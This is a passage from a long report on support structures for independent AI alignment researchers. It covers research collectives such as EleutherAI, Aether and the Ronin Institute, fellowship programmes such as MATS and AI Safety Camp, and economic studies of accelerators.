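Suppose the researcher whose proof keeps failing belonged to a group like this. The others would read about the first failure within a day or two. If they were her coauthors and all three were working towards the same conference deadline, her delay could prevent them from submitting a paper, so they would have a stronger reason to speak up than someone at the next desk in a shared office. They could also publish without the proof, or leave her off the author list if she had contributed nothing else. But coauthors may come to share her hopes for the proof. A member outside the project would judge the draft more impartially, but in a group of three, everyone may be working on it.

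Peers may also know too little to help. Aether's members tried "pseudo-advising", in which they took research questions to one another, and to some researchers on the MATS extension in London, as if to senior advisers. They planned to do this weekly but cut back because it wasn't reliably valuable. Sometimes they needed to get experiments running rather than discuss ideas, and sometimes nobody they could ask knew the answer. Early-career researchers tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a group of them probably needs some outside advice. Aether has several experienced advisers, including Hobbhahn.

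### Free-riding, management and disputes

The best evidence of free-riding comes from EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) were members and mostly praise the group in their paper *EleutherAI*, which makes their complaints more believable. They report that people who began a project enthusiastically would drift away, deliver assigned work very late or never deliver it.

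A few unreliable members can delay everyone. Suppose a project needs work from five volunteers, and each has an 80% chance of delivering on time. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five deliver on time is only about one in three.

A manager would follow up on a missing part of a project or give it to someone else. Anyone in a collective may do that, but it is nobody's job, and pressing a friend who works for free is unpleasant. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* advises organizers to accept that management will be weird. A member who takes on the role has no formal authority and less time for research.

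Two or three people who fall out can split up and lose little except the project. Splitting up is harder once a group has a name, a bank account or a lot of shared code, because somebody has to decide who keeps them, and a collective may not have a board to do that as a nonprofit does. Larger groups also have more relationships that can go wrong, since three people form three pairs and 20 people form 190.

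### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to build an open version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. A member with an idea would often run the first experiments alone, recruit volunteers if the idea looked promising, and then ask for some of the group's donated computing power.

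Almost all discussion was public. According to Phang and colleagues, this attracted suggestions from outside researchers with similar problems, and the light-hearted tone made people more willing to share negative results and half-supported guesses. It also let others publish the group's ideas first, but members thought openness was worth it. Openness is a more serious problem for some safety research, because nobody can check every public conversation for harmful information.

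By the end of 2020 the volunteers had released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. In early 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the largest open-source language model. They had the advantages of a famous goal and free computing power, which a small group working on an obscure theory would lack.

EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. According to EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*, most contributors couldn't keep doing cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour work week. Many core members had already left to take jobs or start organizations. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, which works on alignment, and other members had started two more research groups. More than 20 regular contributors were now doing research full-time. The NonProfit Times reported that the change would allow longer projects than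 volunteers could manage.

When it became an institute, EleutherAI acquired named leaders and a board, but it still works mainly through its public server, where employees and volunteers mix. By its own account, it now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its research has led to more than 200 papers, and its safety work includes safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify.

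Beginners seem to have lost the most. Phang and colleagues had seen people with hardly any background in computer science become core contributors or lead projects within weeks. The institute now asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe, though it also runs a five-week mentored programme for them. The institute also has to raise money for salaries. Its first backers included Stability AI and Hugging Face, according to Marchuk in *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*. The volunteers had also relied on donors for money and computing power, but they worked unpaid, so no one's income depended on the donations.

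### MIRIx and ML Collective

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was one of the first to work on alignment, tried a much cheaper kind of collective. In May 2014 it announced MIRIx, a programme that reimbursed mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers for the expenses of workshops they organized themselves, but paid no salaries (MIRI, 2014). A workshop could be a multi-day attempt on a specific problem, or a few friends meeting to read MIRI's papers, scribble on whiteboards and go out to dinner.

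MIRI lists 15 groups, from Seattle and Tel Aviv to Kagoshima in Japan, and says it discontinued the programme as of 2024. Some groups had already faded by then. In its guide to running them, MIRI mentioned that the Seattle group was restarting.

Nobody seems to have counted what the groups produced. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that one workshop it ran with MIRI generated research ideas and comments on the technical agenda for AI safety. But that workshop brought together established figures such as Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary local group produced. MIRI also wanted MIRIx to introduce people to the subject and help it find researchers to hire. By that standard, a group that read papers for a year and sent one member to MIRI would have succeeded, even if it never produced a result of its own.

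ML Collective, which Liu co-founded, has lasted without becoming an employer. It is a registered charity and says that volunteers run all of it. It is free to join and offers a "research home" to anyone who wants to improve at machine-learning research, whatever their background or employer, and members can find collaborators and mentors there. Phang and colleagues described it as more of a hub for connecting researchers than a laboratory, so it doesn't depend on dozens of volunteers finishing one big project.

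Liu was running ML Collective while employed as a scientist and manager at Google DeepMind, according to her biography on the website of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. An independent alignment researcher could join for colleagues and advice, but would still need a grant to live on.

### The Ronin Institute

The Ronin Institute gave scholars in any field an affiliation without a university post. It was a New Jersey charity, incorporated in 2012, that also administered research grants. It called its governance a "do-ocracy", in which responsibility goes to whoever steps up to do the work. Volunteers ran events, membership and technical services, while the board handled grants and finance. Members could form interest groups, which lasted as long as people took part.

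The Ronin Institute dissolved itself in September 2024. *Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0) By-laws Group Progress Update* (Saydjari, 2025) reports that three board members decided to resign and close it. In *RI grant funding, summary financials and closing accounts*, an online discussion started by Di Maio (2025), a former scholar said that more than $3.5 million in grants had passed through the institute in its last two years, that the board gave tiredness as its reason for closing in its final letter, and that at least two grantees couldn't access their money. These are one side's claims, and nobody has shown that the board did anything wrong. If they are roughly right, a volunteer board had taken on much of the work of a fiscal sponsor without the staff for it.

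Other members founded a successor, the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0), in California in April 2025. Most of its interim council had drafted the bylaws and got their seats by volunteering for the work. Some former members objected online that the council had appointed itself, that the list of people credited with the bylaws was incomplete, and that nobody had explained the choice of California. In a survey, slightly more people had preferred Colorado. A supporter replied that members would be able to amend the bylaws and invited the critics to stand for election.

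The old institute no longer existed, so its members had no body to rule on the dispute. A do-ocracy makes this worse, because the people who do the work hold the power, and anyone who thinks the work is being done badly has no vote. In November 2025, a separate group was still writing to scholars as the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship (General Partnership). In *updates, site etc* (2025), it asked what legal liabilities members of the new institute would take on.

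RIIS 2.0 now accepts members and has elected a new council, which is due to take office on 27 October 2026. Applicants need the equivalent of a year of university study and an honest intention to pursue scholarship, and they must attend an event before they apply. Membership costs $100 a year and includes a vote, an email address, access to an online community and the right to put the institute's name on papers. RIIS 2.0 states that its name on a paper doesn't mean it has reviewed the research. It has no paid staff and doesn't currently administer grants.

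The new institute has a written complaints procedure, set out in RIIS 2.0's *Affiliation Agreement* (2026). A council member and some colleagues first look into a complaint. If it is serious, a panel of three impartial members interviews both sides, and the council then decides. The council can issue a warning or end someone's affiliation, and either side can appeal within 14 days. The procedure only covers breaches of the institute's policies, so two members who disagree about whether their joint proof works, or whose name should come first on the paper, would still have to settle it themselves.

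For an alignment researcher, $100 buys a name for a paper and some company, but probably few people who know the subject.

### From collective to organization

Aether is the clearest recent example of a collective in alignment research, and it is already turning into an organization. In August 2024, its two founding members called for a core team of four to six full-time researchers. They planned to seek about $25,000 per person for a seven-month trial starting that October. They promised members considerable freedom to shape the research, and warned that the group might get no funding or make no progress.

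Full-time work began seven months late with three people, only one of whom had signed the original call. By July 2025, Aether had about $200,000 from an anonymous funder to cover salaries and expenses until December (Aether, 2025). The funder had agreed on a broad subject with the group, the safety of agents built on language models, and otherwise left it free to set its own goals.

In January 2026 the same three people advertised for one or two researchers at about $100,000 a year, on contracts to the end of 2026. Applicants would normally work with the group part-time for one to three months first. Aether said that a great hire could help it become a more established organization, like Apollo or Redwood, and that new staff could substantially influence the agenda. The offer is generous, but new researchers would join as employees.

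Aether may never have been a pure collective, since Subramani, one of the two people who wrote the original call, describes himself as its founder and says he runs it. LessWrong's *Aether* (2026) calls it an AI safety research organization and lists its posts. One post, with 15 authors, estimates how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning.

Hobbhahn had recommended much the same path in 2022, from a small trial group to an organization. This path lets people find out whether they can work together before anyone has to run an organization. The founder who closed a safety company in 2026 after two splits with cofounders might have found this out in a collective, with less to lose. Starting this way also helps people build the shared history that most of the few new collaborations at the Lightcone Offices depended on.

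EleutherAI and Aether both support the claim that successful collectives become organizations, but they are only two cases, and groups that fail early rarely publish a history. ML Collective is an exception, still run entirely by volunteers. Another is the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits AI training data and which EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* describes as a volunteer collective. Incorporation doesn't guarantee that a volunteer group will be stable, since the Ronin Institute collapsed after 12 years as a legal organization.

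The pressure to change seems to come mainly from money and time. A collective can last for years if its members earn a living elsewhere and give it only a few hours a week. Once they want to do research together full-time, somebody has to receive the grants and pay the salaries, and whoever does this begins to have an employer's powers. Members with their own personal grants could put this off, but each would still face gaps between grants, and a group of three could lose a member if one application failed.

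A collective looks like a good way to begin but a weak basis for a project that needs several people's full attention for years. If the group succeeds, it may become an employer, and a solo researcher who wants to stay independent would then have to choose between joining the staff and working alone again. EleutherAI avoids forcing that choice by letting volunteers work alongside its staff, although the volunteers still have to find their own income. Members of a new group could agree at the start when they will decide whether to become an organization, and who keeps the code, the name and any remaining money if they split up.

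## Fellowship cohorts and their extension phases

In a research collective, nobody has the job of following up on late work. Fellowship programmes pay people to do it.

MATS, the largest fellowship in AI safety, had 631 alumni by August 2026. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, that summer's cohort was its biggest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then added an autumn cohort and plans to run three a year.

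### From application to extension

Applicants to MATS first choose one or more of seven tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. They describe their background, name two referees, write short answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass may have further assessments, which in the empirical track include a coding test of three to five hours. They then apply to "streams", each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. Mentors may interview applicants or set them a work test before ranking them. MATS decides on offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

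According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS selects mentors first and then looks for fellows who suit them, because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. An applicant whose agenda interests none of the mentors will probably not get in, even if the agenda is excellent.

MATS fellows work full-time, mostly from offices in Berkeley or London. MATS gives them a stipend and a computing budget, and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. They can then apply for an extension phase, which starts about two weeks later. They can spend it in Berkeley, in London or at home. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, about 80% of those who apply for an extension get one.

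The terms have changed with almost every recent cohort:

| | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |
| Extension, on the autumn 2026 terms | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | $8,000 a month |

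The extension stipend comes to about $92,000 over a full year, close to what Wentworth earned from grants in 2021. The computing budget for that year would add $96,000, which alone is more than the average BlueDot career grant.

### Who chooses the question

MATS describes itself as an independent research programme, but fellows' freedom depends heavily on the stream. In one autumn 2026 stream on benchmarks for defending against cyberattacks, mentors assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". In another, on AI systems that secretly work against their developers' intentions, mentors set the general direction.

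Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start of the programme, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows spend about a week trying projects out and then state their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has an assigned project, and its main mentor makes most decisions on key milestones. One of the biosecurity mentors gives fellows much more freedom and lets them propose ideas the mentor has never considered, though the mentor still has to agree to the choice.

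Nearly every fellow has what research on industrial laboratories calls operational autonomy (choosing how to work on a problem), but only some have strategic autonomy (choosing the problem). Rocket and colleagues found that in winter 2023–24 mentors most often "shaped" the fellow's project. Some mentors assigned a topic or offered a list.

Most fellows in the main programme are therefore not fully independent researchers, even though nobody employs them. Someone who already has a research agenda might do better to wait for a mentor who wants to supervise it.

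### Mentors and research managers

The mentor gives feedback on the research and often sets its direction. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, although some streams offer as little as 30 minutes. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week. Mentors also hold fellows accountable to some extent, because MATS has relied on mentors' endorsements when deciding on extensions.

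*About my Job*, by a research manager who worked mostly with extension fellows in London in 2025, describes managing each fellow through a weekly meeting of about half an hour, followed by about an hour of other work. At the meeting, the manager and fellow discuss the fellow's progress and well-being, question the next experiments, set goals for the week and prepare for the mentor. Afterwards, the manager might comment on a draft, help with a job application or sort out a computing problem.

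The manager could often help by asking general questions about priorities and uncertainties, without understanding the technical details. The manager had to make a conscious effort to challenge a fellow's plans, and thought that too much support and too little criticism early in a project could lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments.

Other programmes make a similar distinction between the two roles. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, another fellowship provider, told applicants in its job advertisement *Research Manager, AI Safety* that they wouldn't set research directions or objectives, because "mentors and fellows own that". In practice, though, some research managers at MATS comment on whether a direction is promising, and they have more scope to do this during the extension.

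Fellowships are the best evidence in alignment research that someone other than an employer can manage researchers. Their research managers help hundreds of people whom they can't fire or order to change projects.

### What a fellow tells the manager

MATS used to keep this support separate from evaluation. Its staff held optional meetings with fellows about planning, productivity and careers, and usually didn't meet the mentors. Rocket and colleagues give a good reason for the separation: fellows may hide problems from mentors, who judge whether fellows should progress.

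In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different approach with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez. A staff member met each fellow weekly to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS made this the usual form of support from the next cohort.

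Another mentor said the manager's weekly meetings had revealed small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise probably have missed or noticed much later. The mentor could then deal with them at the next opportunity.

A manager who reports to a fellow's mentor can help get problems solved, but fellows may tell that manager about fewer of them. MATS has tried to limit this by asking for fellows' consent and leaving sensitive matters out of the notes. If the researcher whose proof keeps failing is a fellow who wants an extension, she might ask her manager not to mention the third failure until MATS has decided whether to grant it. If the manager agrees, her mentor, the person most likely to find the mistake, won't know to look for it.

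### How much research managers help

Fifty-six of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 completed the final survey, and 92% of them had met a research manager at least once. The median fellow estimated that this support let them accomplish 10% more and gave them ten extra productive hours over the ten weeks.

Those two estimates are hard to reconcile. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 400 hours, so ten extra hours is only 2.5% more. If both estimates are right, most of the benefit came from using the same hours better, for example by dropping a weak experiment sooner. People may also not be very good at estimating such things.

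The median fellow said the meetings with managers were worth as much as a $1,000 grant, and the median mentor said $3,000. If managers spent an hour and a half a week on each fellow, as in London in 2025, the fellow's figure comes to about $67 per hour of a manager's time. A solo researcher might value a manager more than the fellows did, because the fellows already had a mentor.

One experienced researcher didn't need a research manager to stay on track, and 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably have stepped in and done the manager's job better. Of the mentors who worked with a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience.

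Research managers also seem to be scarce. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a May 2026 post, reports Ryan Kidd's view that a shortage of them is holding the field back. A solo researcher who can afford to hire one part-time might have trouble finding one.

### The extension of spring 2024

The most direct evidence on adding support to self-directed alignment research comes from the extension that MATS ran from April to July 2024. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

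These fellows were much closer to being independent researchers than those in the main programme. They had personal grants, saw their mentors less often and had hardly any set programme to follow. MATS provided research management and office access.

It surveyed 16 of them, mostly in London, near the end of the extension. About five months later, it heard from 18 through a second survey and interviews. The results therefore leave out half or more of the group.

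About 45% of the 36 fellows worked from LISA's office in London, compared with the 56% Rocket and colleagues had expected. Another 11% worked from FAR Labs in Berkeley, and 45% worked remotely, mostly citing visas or personal reasons. Among fellows who signed up for a desk at LISA, 58% used it regularly, 25% less often, and 17% hardly ever or never. A sizable minority can't have benefited much from the company and casual feedback of a shared office.

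All the fellows had regular research management, and most described it as very helpful. MATS concluded that it helped more than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved. Fellows said it gave them emotional support, accountability, help with priorities and someone to discuss technical ideas with. The London team had grown to two full-time research managers. If they split all 36 fellows evenly, each managed 18, as many as the Anthropic manager whom Kidd mentioned. But managing was their main job, whereas a senior researcher has to fit it around research.

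Some junior fellows weren't sure how to use a manager and wanted managers to approach them more, so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". MATS thought managers should give more explicit guidance, though fellows would still decide how much of it to use. The arrangement is therefore stronger on management than on accountability, since a fellow could ignore the advice without losing their grant.

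No fellows dropped out. They each had a grant, a manager and a mentor, and when they rated their output against their own goals, about a third said they had fallen short, a third had met their goals and a third had exceeded them. The shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that the support failed, because ambitious people set goals that are hard to meet.

Every fellow valued the extra freedom. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it was less structured and left more time to explore and collaborate. But some felt isolated. Fellows wanted more accountability without losing control of their research, and suggested soft deadlines, more technical discussion within the group and optional meetings for people working remotely.

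Even a good manager can miss an obvious connection between fellows. One group of new fellows set out to extend an earlier fellow's research but at first had no contact with that person. MATS thought an early introduction could have saved the group several weeks.

### Publications and jobs after the extension

About 75% of the fellows published their research in some form, such as a conference paper, a blog post or a code library. In its summary, MATS reports that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, or about 43% of all the fellows, but in the main text it reports that 57% of all the fellows published a peer-reviewed paper. Either result would be respectable for a few months' work, although the fellows had begun their projects in the main programme.

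Some of the career figures are also inconsistent. This table converts the percentages into numbers of people, assuming that they refer to the 18 who answered the later survey.

| Situation about five months later | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| No job or other paid position | 17% | 3 |
| Job at a safety organization | 6% in the summary, about 17% in the main text | 1 or 3 |
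| Gaining skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |

One more person had cofounded Decode Research, a new safety organization. If three people had jobs at safety organizations, the total is 18, so the higher figure is probably right. The main text also dates these outcomes to three months after the programme in one place and five months elsewhere. Five fits better, because the extension ended in late July and the data run to early December.

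Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that build the most capable models. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role, but not to work on safety.

A third of the group, six people, were working independently, which could mean that the extension had made solo research sustainable or that they couldn't get the jobs they wanted. MATS reports that several were looking for a permanent post, so at least some of the six would have preferred employment.

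Four people from the same extension answered the MATS alumni survey in 2025. MATS lists all four as working at both AI safety organizations and frontier laboratories. Even if some companies count as both, four voluntary responses are too few to change the overall conclusion.

### What alumni valued

Unlike the 2025 survey, an earlier one counted independent researchers separately. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied, 46% of those it asked. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% (about 21 people) were doing alignment research independently. Even if none of the other alumni worked independently, those 21 would be 13% of everyone who had taken part.

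Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong. Among those who described a publication, 78% thought it possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but only 8% thought MATS had made it much better. These answers suggest that the programme does more to get research started and finished than to raise its quality.

Alumni valued their fellow participants at least as highly as their mentors. For 82%, peers were the most valuable part of the fellowship or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The less useful mentors generally had very little time or less experience. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with giving them professional contacts. Only 13 named one-to-one support from MATS staff.

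Marius Hobbhahn has explained more specifically why the cohort mattered. On its home page, MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. Founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let people watch one another's research before committing to anything. The Lightcone Offices also brought researchers together, but produced few new collaborations. Cohorts may have an advantage because everyone arrives at once, at a similar stage and with a project to finish.

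Some people also complained. One found that preparing the research plan and a short talk took a lot of time away from research. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and came away feeling that they had no place in the field. A third had tried living on short grants and found it too stressful to continue.

In August 2026, MATS reported that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. Its previous figure, from the spring, was 80% of those who graduated before 2025. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find work, so the drop doesn't show that prospects have worsened. MATS doesn't say how it found out about the alumni who don't answer surveys.

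### What fellows would otherwise have done

Judging whether a fellowship improves on solo research requires knowing how many fellows would otherwise have worked alone. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, 24% of fellows said they would most likely have done independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 13% would have done it with a mentor, 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

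About three-quarters of the group, then, would not have been doing solo research without MATS. If one of them now works in AI safety, the programme may have helped them change careers, but this isn't evidence that supported researchers do better than unsupported ones.

Thomas Larsen, who took part in 2022, estimated in a testimonial that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. On his own, he said, he would have studied a mathematical theory because he liked it, without knowing which parts of the problem mattered. His account suggests that he most needed someone to change his direction. Such help reduces a researcher's flexibility somewhat, but Larsen was glad of it.

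In an optional survey in summer 2023, MATS asked fellows to compare the programme with what they would probably have done otherwise. Seventeen of the 60 answered. Nine said they would have used the summer somewhat less usefully without MATS, and eight said much less usefully. Fellows who had a disappointing summer may not have responded, and those who did could only guess how their summer would have gone without MATS.

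### How much selection could explain

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by who was admitted rather than by the arrangement itself. It could be very large at MATS, which reports that its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

The extension fellows of 2024 had been through even more selection. Of the 429 people who applied to the winter programme, 63 got in, 50 of those applied to extend, and 36 succeeded, about 8% of the original applicants. A mentor had vouched for each of them, and they had persuaded a funder to pay. Many would probably have published something that summer wherever they worked.

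*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's own data, found that scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. In three cohorts, everything in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. These results might seem to suggest that selection matters less.

But these results only compare admitted fellows with one another. Height may be a poor predictor of which professional basketball players score most, even though the players are far taller than average. Similarly, MATS may be bad at predicting which of its fellows will do best and still admit people who are much stronger than those it rejects.

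The same analysis points to a fairer comparison. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. People on the waiting list who never got a place must have been close to admission, and in two years MATS could compare them with fellows who only just got in. The two groups would still differ a little, but much less than fellows differ from the average applicant.

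High ratings are also weak evidence, because fellows are judging a programme that has just given them housing, money and friends. Participants in one recent cohort rated MATS 9.4 out of 10 on average. After summer 2023, MATS pointed out that mentors had rated their support for continuing the research at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of fellows. The figure for ratings of 9 or 10 was 46%. One reader objected that people inflate such scores and that a 7 is close to neutral. A mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, so the mentors seem not to have agreed on what the scores meant.

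### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp runs a much cheaper kind of cohort, which meets online for three months. Its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. According to the camp's *11th edition* page, that edition had 27 public projects, and everyone was to work ten hours a week and join weekly meetings.

At AI Safety Camp, someone with an idea applies to lead a project, and the plan doesn't have to be fully formed. The organizers comment on the plan, have at least one call with anyone who applies on time, and then judge the revised version. An accepted leader chooses a team from the people who apply to join.

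A project leader is still independent, because they chose the question, the camp doesn't pay them, and the organizers have little power over them once the project has begun. Team members have less say because they choose from a list of other people's projects, but they are volunteers and can leave.

Weekly meetings provide most of the accountability. Chris Leong, who led a project on AI systems that give wise advice, said the meetings had several times made him finish work he would otherwise have put off. His team had no power over him, but he would have had to tell them he hadn't done the work. The team also changed his research by finding things to read and suggesting ideas he would never have considered.

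Leong thought the camp should filter projects more strictly, since newcomers can't easily judge whether an idea is worth three months. Linda Linsefors, one of the organizers, replied that every project already needed a plausible account of how it would help. In this design, researchers choose their own direction but may never hear from anyone senior that it is a poor one.

In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding request on Manifund, Ellen asked for $40,000 to run 25 projects and planned to add about $21,000 left from earlier camps. Together, these would provide roughly $2,400 per project, or about $490 per person if teams were the same size as in an earlier edition, which had 130 people in 26 projects. By comparison, Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800.

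The gap is so wide partly because MATS fellows get a stipend, housing and nearly four times as many hours of research, while camp participants have to support themselves. Ellen also asked for enough to pay stipends of $1,000 to $1,500, which would have brought the total to $300,000, but he raised about $45,000. For the 2026 edition, the camp told prospective leaders that it had no money for stipends.

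The organizers say alumni have found 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organizations, and that projects from the camp later received $1.4 million in grants. They list only the successes they know of and can't say how many would have happened without the camp. One donor thought the camp produced more researchers per dollar than any comparable programme, but admitted this was mostly an impression. Another gave $1,000 but wondered why more donors weren't interested, and whether the camp's quality had fallen.

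### The AI Alignment Foundation fellowship

At the other extreme, the AI Alignment Foundation's 2026 fellowship gave fellows close daily support and much less choice. It offered six places on an eight-week, fully remote programme starting on 8 September, with a $12,000 stipend and all computing costs paid. The foundation ran the programme with AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment team.

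AE Studio's team set the research direction, focusing on approaches it considered neglected. Fellows worked in teams at the pace of an industry research group, and a research manager worked with each team every day. Every team was to produce a LessWrong post, and a paper if the results justified one.

A fellow on these terms is doing something like a short job on someone else's agenda, not independent research. If the researcher with the failed proof had joined, she would probably have had to stop working on it. But if she had got stuck on the new project, her manager would have known within a day or two and could have raised it with the people who set the direction.

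The fellowship may still add variety to the field, since the host deliberately chose unusual approaches. In that case the variety would come from the host's judgement. The programme is too recent for there to be evidence of what became of its fellows.

The designs offer very different combinations of freedom and support:

| Role | Who chooses the question | Regular management | Still independent? |
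|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow, main programme | The mentor, or the mentor and fellow together | Research manager, usually weekly | Rarely in full |
| MATS fellow, 2024 extension | Mostly the fellow | Research manager, weekly for many | Yes, with a mentor's advice |
| AI Safety Camp project leader | The leader, if the organizers accept the plan | None; the leader runs a weekly team meeting | Yes |
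| AI Safety Camp team member | The project leader | The project leader | Only in being free to leave |
| AI Alignment Foundation fellow | The host's research team | Research manager, daily | No |

### When the term ends

A fellowship ends on a fixed date, whatever state the research is in. After the 2024 extension, some alumni had collaborators, money and a clear plan. MATS observed that those who lacked some of these typically felt stuck and weren't doing their best work. It called the three unemployed alumni a partial failure of its efforts to prepare fellows for leaving. The common causes were the lack of a backup plan, difficulty moving from a supervised programme into industry, and too little skill or experience.

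During the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows came to see most obstacles to a career in alignment as smaller, especially the lack of mentors and collaborators, but they came to see funding as a bigger one. Most of those considering independent research also worried about its stability.

MATS has since changed the extension in ways that postpone the problem. The extension now lasts six to 12 months instead of four, and MATS offers the stipend and computing budget itself. Fellows no longer have to find a grant before they can start, which matters more now that the Long-Term Future Fund has closed.

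The change also gives MATS more power. A fellow who fell out with MATS in 2024 would have lost a manager and perhaps a desk, but could have kept working with money from their own grant. A fellow in 2026 could also lose their income and computing budget. Fellows may have as much day-to-day freedom as before, but they now depend on MATS for almost everything an employer would supply, and all of it ends at the same time.

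Few arrangements offer the same support afterwards. Principles of Intelligence has stopped actively enrolling affiliates. Kidd planned a residency of one to two years at MATS, but it was for senior researchers. Alumni of the 2024 extension asked for mentoring and research management to continue. MATS wasn't sure that continuing them would be worth the cost, and thought alumni could form groups to support one another. Such a group could keep up the weekly meetings at almost no cost, but its members would have to manage one another without pay.

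## What controlled studies of similar arrangements found

Surveys and testimonials from alignment programmes can't separate an arrangement's effect on people from differences in who got in. Economists have come closer in other fields, mostly with young companies, by studying cases in which chance, or something close to it, decided who got a desk, an adviser or a group of peers.

Like independent researchers, start-up founders choose their own direction without a boss and live on money that will run out. Many join an accelerator, which admits a cohort of companies for a fixed term and gives them money, office space and often advice, much as a fellowship does for researchers.

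### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Suppose a fellowship ranks its applicants and offers places to the top 100. The applicants ranked 98th and 103rd are almost equally good, and one kinder judge could have swapped them. Comparing people just above the cutoff with people just below it therefore avoids most of the large selection effect in comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected. If those just above the cutoff later do much better, the fellowship is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

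Programmes rarely follow their rankings exactly. Some people decline a place, and others from below the line take it. These invented numbers show how to allow for that:

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Took part | 80 | 30 |
| Published within two years | 45 | 40 |

Five more people published in the group above the line than in the group below it, but only 50 more took part in the fellowship. If the fellowship caused the whole difference, it raised the chance of publishing among those 50 people by 5 ÷ 50, or ten percentage points.

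Dividing by the difference in participation also magnifies the effect of chance. If two more people below the line had happened to publish, the estimate would have dropped from ten points to six. The method fails if applicants can control which side of the line they land on. Even when it works, it only measures the effect on people near the line, and the strongest applicants might gain more or less.

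### Money and a desk, with and without progress meetings

*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) applied this method to Start-Up Chile, an accelerator sponsored by the Chilean government. Leatherbee was on the programme's advisory board at the time. Participants received about $40,000, without giving up any shares, and six months in a shared office. Outside judges scored the applications, and the programme normally accepted about the top 100 in each round. The data cover seven rounds, with 3,258 applicants and 616 participants.

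Among companies near the cut-off, participants were not clearly more likely than other applicants to raise money from investors later. For companies within 50 places of the cut-off, the estimated effect of the programme was a loss of half a percentage point. Other versions of the calculation gave small gains or losses, and none was statistically significant. A simple comparison of all applicants makes the programme look much more effective, because participants were about six percentage points more likely than other applicants to raise money, when only 2.6% of all applicants did so.

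These results don't show that money and a desk are useless. Being above the line made these companies only about 30 points more likely to take part, so the calculation more than tripled any noise in the data. The margin of error runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 17, so a very large benefit can't be ruled out. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, however, thought most of their tests could have detected an effect. They suggested that basic help might speed up both success and failure, leaving the average almost unchanged.

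From the fourth round onwards, participants could also compete for a place in what the economists call the entrepreneurship school. Founders who got in met for 30 minutes every month with staff, other founders and industry experts. They set their own goals, and the group held them to those goals. None of the advisers received pay or a share in the company. The programme also advertised these founders on its website and introduced them to prominent visitors.

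Founders competed for these places with a five-minute pitch, and 59 of the 276 got in. Staff generally rejected anyone who scored below 3.6 out of 5, a threshold that neither the founders nor the judges knew about. Scoring above it raised a founder's chance of getting in by about 50 percentage points.

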